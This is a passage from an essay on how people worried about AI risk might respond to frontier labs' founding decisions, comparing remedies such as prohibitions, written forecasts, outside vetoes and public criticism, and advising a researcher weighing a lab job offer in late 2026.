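But people can reinterpret rules. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a rule of thumb to avoid work whose primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI. The word "primary" can be interpreted in many ways. Schulman could have said that WebGPT's primary effect was to make models more honest.

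Rules are harder to bend when they depend on facts outsiders can check, such as whether a person has founded an AI company or joined a team that trains frontier models. Outsiders can't check what the main effect of her work will be. However, such a crude rule also forbids some work that would have helped.

When a rule depends on effects, measurement can replace some of the argument. A commenter under *What just happened?* described research that compared safety benchmarks (standard tests of a model's safety) with tests of general ability. On about half of the safety benchmarks, models' scores closely tracked their general ability, so a team could raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. The commenter's team wants researchers to report this correlation instead of arguing that a benchmark matters for safety.

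The founders could also have asked for permission. Saunders wants such decisions to rest on the broadest legitimate authority available. At a minimum, he would involve people who have no money or power at stake. Because the whole world bears the risk, he would also consult people in other countries and try to learn what the public thinks. He notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from most of Congress, and he accepts secrecy only when current intelligence shows a specific threat. AI companies have already told the public that their products might kill everyone, so the need for secrecy is a weak reason for them not to ask.

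Politicians may handle a request for a pause badly. Ngo can easily imagine a law presented as a pause on AI that in practice reserves it for one political party, the president's favourite company or the military. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group has always asked for an international agreement that restricts computing power through the chip supply chain. That demand is harder to twist, but campaigners still can't control what legislators do with it. According to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*, Senator Bernie Sanders and other US legislators have introduced legislation calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. A vote on it would come closer to asking for the public's consent than anything the founders did, though Congress can't consent for the rest of the world.

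Ngo suggests deciding as if you were choosing for many more people than yourself, which is looser than a prohibition. One of his reasons is the moral idea, associated with Kant, that you should act only as you could want everyone to act. Other reasons are about consequences, since people may copy you or reach the same decision through similar reasoning. He also thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because when you underestimate it, your actions matter more than you realised.

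This way of thinking changes the answer when the first few people to do something have a different effect from the next thousand. Suppose ten worried employees are enough to raise the alarm inside a company, and every employee speeds the company up by the same small amount. An engineer who thinks only about herself may hope to be one of the ten. If she imagines choosing for a thousand people like her, she will see that 990 of them would speed the company up without helping to raise the alarm.

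However, the answer depends on whom you imagine and what else they could do, so Ngo's opponents could use the same idea to argue that worried people must work in the labs. Ngo advises applying the rule too often rather than too rarely, because a person who gives up some benefit by following it at least earns trust. That is sensible for someone considering an ordinary job at a large company, but less convincing for a job that only a few people could do. Ngo admits that the rule is blunt for people in unusual situations.

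### If the forecasts were wrong

A person who accepts the founders' principle but thinks they got the numbers wrong should want better numbers. An easy first step is to write down forecasts, with dates, before acting. Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, preferably in their own names, because no one person has to answer for a group statement. He applies this to himself, arguing that research is reliably valuable if people of high integrity do it and aim at deep scientific understanding. He expects readers to trust him less if he abandons that standard without explaining why.

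The most important forecasts can never be checked, but people can forecast the steps by which their actions might do harm. In December 2015 OpenAI's founders could have written down how they expected DeepMind to respond to their recruiting, and checked the prediction within weeks. Someone starting a lab today could predict how much its closest rival will spend on training next year, how long the rival will test its next model, and what share of her own staff will be working on capabilities in three years. These predictions don't directly measure how much her lab speeds up AI development, but if they all turn out wrong in the direction that favoured starting the lab, she should distrust her estimate of the speedup too.

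Scoring won't catch small distortions, though. Suppose a founder gives a 30% chance to events that really happen 25% of the time. An error of about that size, combined with two others, was enough to reverse the answer in the earlier example. With a test that wrongly flags one accurate forecaster in twenty, you would need about 500 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and no founder starts enough companies to produce that many. It would be better to get the estimates from forecasters with no stake in the project, and to ask the founder to explain publicly where she disagrees. The outsiders may make errors just as large as hers, but they have less reason to err in favour of going ahead.

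People in a race also need to decide in advance what would make them stop. Saunders wants them to write down these conditions and have a plan for acting on them. One condition is a lead large enough that there is no need to go faster. Another is a change in the competitors that makes your own victory less desirable. For an AI company, stopping could mean concentrating on making its models reliable instead of more intelligent, and he doesn't expect it to send everyone home.

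Saunders also warns against racing your own shadow, meaning a rival whose progress you haven't checked. Anyone who wants to race China, for example, should find out which data centres China is really building. Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt helped start the American atomic bomb project, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

A company that writes its own stopping conditions can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Such conditions are more reliable if a regulator or court can enforce them and the company can't change them without someone else's agreement.

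The remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to consult others before acting alone. Suppose nine groups each have the same 84% chance as before of recognising a harmful step. If any of them may go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 79%. If they all follow a majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.7%. But voting only cancels independent errors, so OpenAI's founders would have learned little from friends who had read the same books, and more from someone like Hassabis, who objected and, as a rival, had reason to look for faults.

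Deferring to peers can also silence the one person who is right. Very few people worried about advanced AI in 2000, and a habit of deferring to the majority would have kept them quiet. So deference should apply to actions that are hard to undo, such as starting a competitor or releasing a model's weights, and not to criticism.

### If ambition and incentives bent the reasoning

Writing down forecasts does little to correct someone whose judgment is biased by money, status or the wish to matter, because she still chooses the questions, the inputs and the stopping conditions. The remedy is to reduce what she stands to gain or to have someone else decide.

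The simplest remedy is to avoid having a financial stake in these companies. Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his stock vested, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably already received their stock. Leaving early is hard, however. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", since pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, and some stay after they think they should leave.

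People outside the companies also face pressure to please. Ngo gives Christiano and Irving only a little credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, because he thinks they moved from one kind of power to another. He has also lowered his opinion of Resolution, an organisation that aims to solve alignment, as a place for open-ended thinking, after events that he sees as a matter of academic freedom. He says they won't make him less vocal, but that such events make it harder for younger researchers with less money to follow the truth wherever it leads. Outside researchers who depend on a handful of funders and employers may be as reluctant to offend them as company staff are to offend their bosses.

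Another remedy is to give a veto to an outsider who gains nothing by saying yes. OpenAI's safety advisers had no veto, because the chief executive could overrule them. Saunders adds that under the exit agreements of the time, OpenAI could have fired a dissenting adviser and then pressed him to sign away his right to tell the public or the government. Anyone who holds a veto therefore needs a job and an income that the company can't take away.

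Too many vetoes create the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse. If nine independent reviewers each have an 84% chance of recognising that a step would help, and any one of them can block it, they will block it 79% of the time. A majority vote would almost always let it through.

Ngo also wants people to criticise their employers publicly. He thinks the community has been too ready to trust people who give to charity or make sacrifices such as going vegan, and that standing up to the powerful when few others do is much better evidence of integrity. One of Christiano's tests of integrity is to imagine that whatever you choose, everyone will know you are the kind of person who chooses it. Keeping quiet about your employer can pass this test, because if everyone knew that you never criticised the company, they would read nothing into your silence. Ngo objects that outsiders don't know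 this, so they take the silence for approval.

Criticism can spread once one person voices it. Fortune (2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, two current Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of what he had said.

Ngo wants the community to go further and treat any defence that depends on counterfactuals nobody can check as rationalisation, unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. Lukas, who had argued with him about how to prove rationalisation, thought such a strict norm would require too much conformity and rule out too many strategies that might do good. Ngo answered that the community had already become rigid, and that people whose strategy had failed should find another or "go sit on a beach somewhere". Lukas replied that the community's work does more good than harm, so things would get worse if everyone stopped.

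Lukas seems right about the norm, because somebody would have to decide who had shown enough integrity, and members would learn to please whoever decided, which is the behaviour Ngo wants to end. Ngo is more convincing when he says he doesn't want a central judge. He asks each person to notice who is willing to talk honestly about the past, and to consider that when choosing whom to work for, fund or join. A few people could do this without the rest agreeing.

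Restraint is harder to reward than criticism, because nobody can see what a person decided not to do. Kulveit's group got no credit for the ideas it didn't pursue. One commenter suggested that people who hold back a dangerous idea could publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. They could reveal the text once others had found the idea, and anyone could check that it matched the hash. Another commenter had considered this and given up, because proving that you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, all for something you don't intend to pursue.

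Refusing a job is easier to prove, since a company either made an offer or it didn't. Ngo wants communities to notice people who turn down such offers, and expects communities that do so to achieve more in the long run. Another commenter complained that people usually can't tell a researcher who chose not to join a lab from one who couldn't get in. A third thought it more practical to hold harm against the people who do it than to reward everyone who did nothing, since anyone can claim to have done nothing.

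### If the decisions were sound

Someone who thinks the founders chose well can still ask what the next person worried about AI risk should do. Marks, who advises against speeding up a favourite company, recommends working at METR, Redwood Research, similar research groups such as Truthful AI and Transluce, the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, or a safety team at a developer. He thinks some people on those safety teams should consider moving to the outside groups.

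He gives little weight to political influence inside a company as a reason to join it. In his experience, Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments, so he would rather gather better evidence than add pressure. The company already has many capabilities staff who care about safety, so one more makes little difference. He also expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI systems do more of the research.

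This may seem odd to anyone who accepts Anthropic's argument that a careful company has to be at the frontier to do any good, because helping it stay there then looks like the most useful job available. Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access and for permission to publish, as METR did at Anthropic. But a company with billions of dollars in revenue can hire engineers without help from people who fear its product. Few organisations check such companies from outside, and one good researcher matters more to a small group. Marks also favours requiring companies to devote a substantial amount of computing power to research and publish the results. That would slow the race and help whichever company is ahead, so nobody would have to guess which one deserves to win.

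### When the remedy doesn't fit

The table shows what each remedy does under each diagnosis. The remedy matches the fault along the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| Remedy | If the moral reasoning was wrong | If the forecasts were wrong | If ambition bent the reasoning | If the decisions were sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prohibitions and public consent | Stops people from imposing the risk without permission | Prevents harmful entry, but also helpful entry | Leaves less room for excuses, if the rule names visible acts | A flat ban forfeits the safety that careful people would have added |
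| Written forecasts, stopping conditions and consulting peers | Gives a precise size to a risk that nobody agreed to | Corrects errors, where the forecasts can resolve | Does little, since a biased person picks the inputs | Costs some time and shows outsiders that the case was good |
| Distance from money, outside vetoes and public criticism | Helps only if the people with vetoes enforce the moral rule | Disinterested people can make the same mistake | Reduces the cause of the bias | May keep out skilled people and block good steps |
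| Better choices at the margin | Leaves the original wrong in place | Repeats the error on a smaller scale | Gives a biased person more estimates to adjust | Improves on a good record |

A remedy that doesn't match the diagnosis can do harm. In the earlier example, a careful newcomer lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18.5%. If those figures are right, a flat ban that keeps the newcomer out adds 120 million expected deaths, out of about eight billion people. Giving a biased founder better forecasting methods may even make things worse. She could still shift her numbers by a fifth, then publish them in a careful-looking report that outsiders would trust more than a hunch.

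Some measures help whichever diagnosis is right. One is a binding limit on all companies, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If legislators approve it after an open debate, it goes some way towards getting the public's consent. It makes the founders' guesses about rivals less important, because every rival faces the same limit, and it takes the decision away from people who profit from speed. People who think the careful companies have done well can support it too, because those companies keep their position relative to the others. But governments have to agree on the limit and enforce it, and a company that obeyed while its rivals cheated would fall behind.

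Independent evaluators help in a similar way without waiting for a treaty. They produce evidence that can correct forecasts, and they neither build the systems nor gain if a particular company wins. But their usefulness is limited by their access, so they need a legal right to see what the companies would rather remove.

### A job offer in late 2026

Suppose a machine learning researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone has a job offer from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind in December 2026. The work she would do there matters more than which company made the offer.

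If the job is to make models more capable, she has good reason to refuse under all four diagnoses. She would be helping to impose the risk and relying on the same uncertain forecasts about speed and safety as the founders. Her high pay would also give her a motive to believe she was right. Even if the founders chose well, Marks's advice would lead her to work elsewhere. The fact that someone else would do the work offers little reassurance. 80,000 Hours points out that a company usually makes an offer to the person it expects to do the job best, so if the work is harmful, she would probably do more harm than her replacement.

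She may hope to find a capabilities job that speeds up AI less. When 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its guide, in August 2024, its impression was that building larger models sped up AI the most and that work done after the main training sped it up less. The next month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning after the main training. So she shouldn't assume that this later work is harmless.

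A job on a safety team is harder to judge. She would have stronger models to study, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than she could expect elsewhere. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research lowers the risk overall even when it also speeds up AI, and ranks some safety jobs among the most valuable there are. But *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much and that the company may forbid her to take what she learns elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake.

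She might also help the company in ways unrelated to her research. Marks, restating what he took to be part of Ngo's view, imagined a recruiter telling capabilities engineers that joining the company would support safety work like his. He thought this worry made a lot of sense, but he prefers to keep his public statements to subjects he knows well. She could publicly say which parts of the company's work she doesn't support, if she is willing to accept the consequences.

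If she thinks she can do more good on the safety team than at METR or a government institute, she should protect her judgment before she accepts. She can write down what she expects to achieve in a year and what would make her leave, and give the list to a friend outside the industry. If the company's stock starts to vest after six months, she could review the list with that friend after five. She should also ask which agreements limit what she may say after leaving. Marks advises talking such choices over with someone who doesn't work at an AI developer, because company staff may pick out favourable evidence or overstate how much good the job would do.

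She shouldn't take the job mainly in the hope of steering the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios. By the time she earned her colleagues' trust, AI systems might be doing most of the work that makes a researcher hard to replace.

People who already work at frontier companies have more influence than outsiders, but *What should you do next?*, from 80,000 Hours, says this influence may soon disappear. It mentions OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. In a forum debate after Coxon's resignation, one person argued that worried employees should refuse harmful tasks and let the company fire them, because that would embarrass it more than a resignation. Others replied that the company could give these employees harmless work and wait for them to make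 a mistake, and that outsiders can verify a resignation much more easily than a quiet refusal.

An OpenAI researcher in that debate had decided before joining not to work on capabilities, but called the experience unusual because of a relaxed manager and an existing reputation in the field. A newcomer without those advantages should get the company to agree in writing on what work she won't do before she accepts the job.
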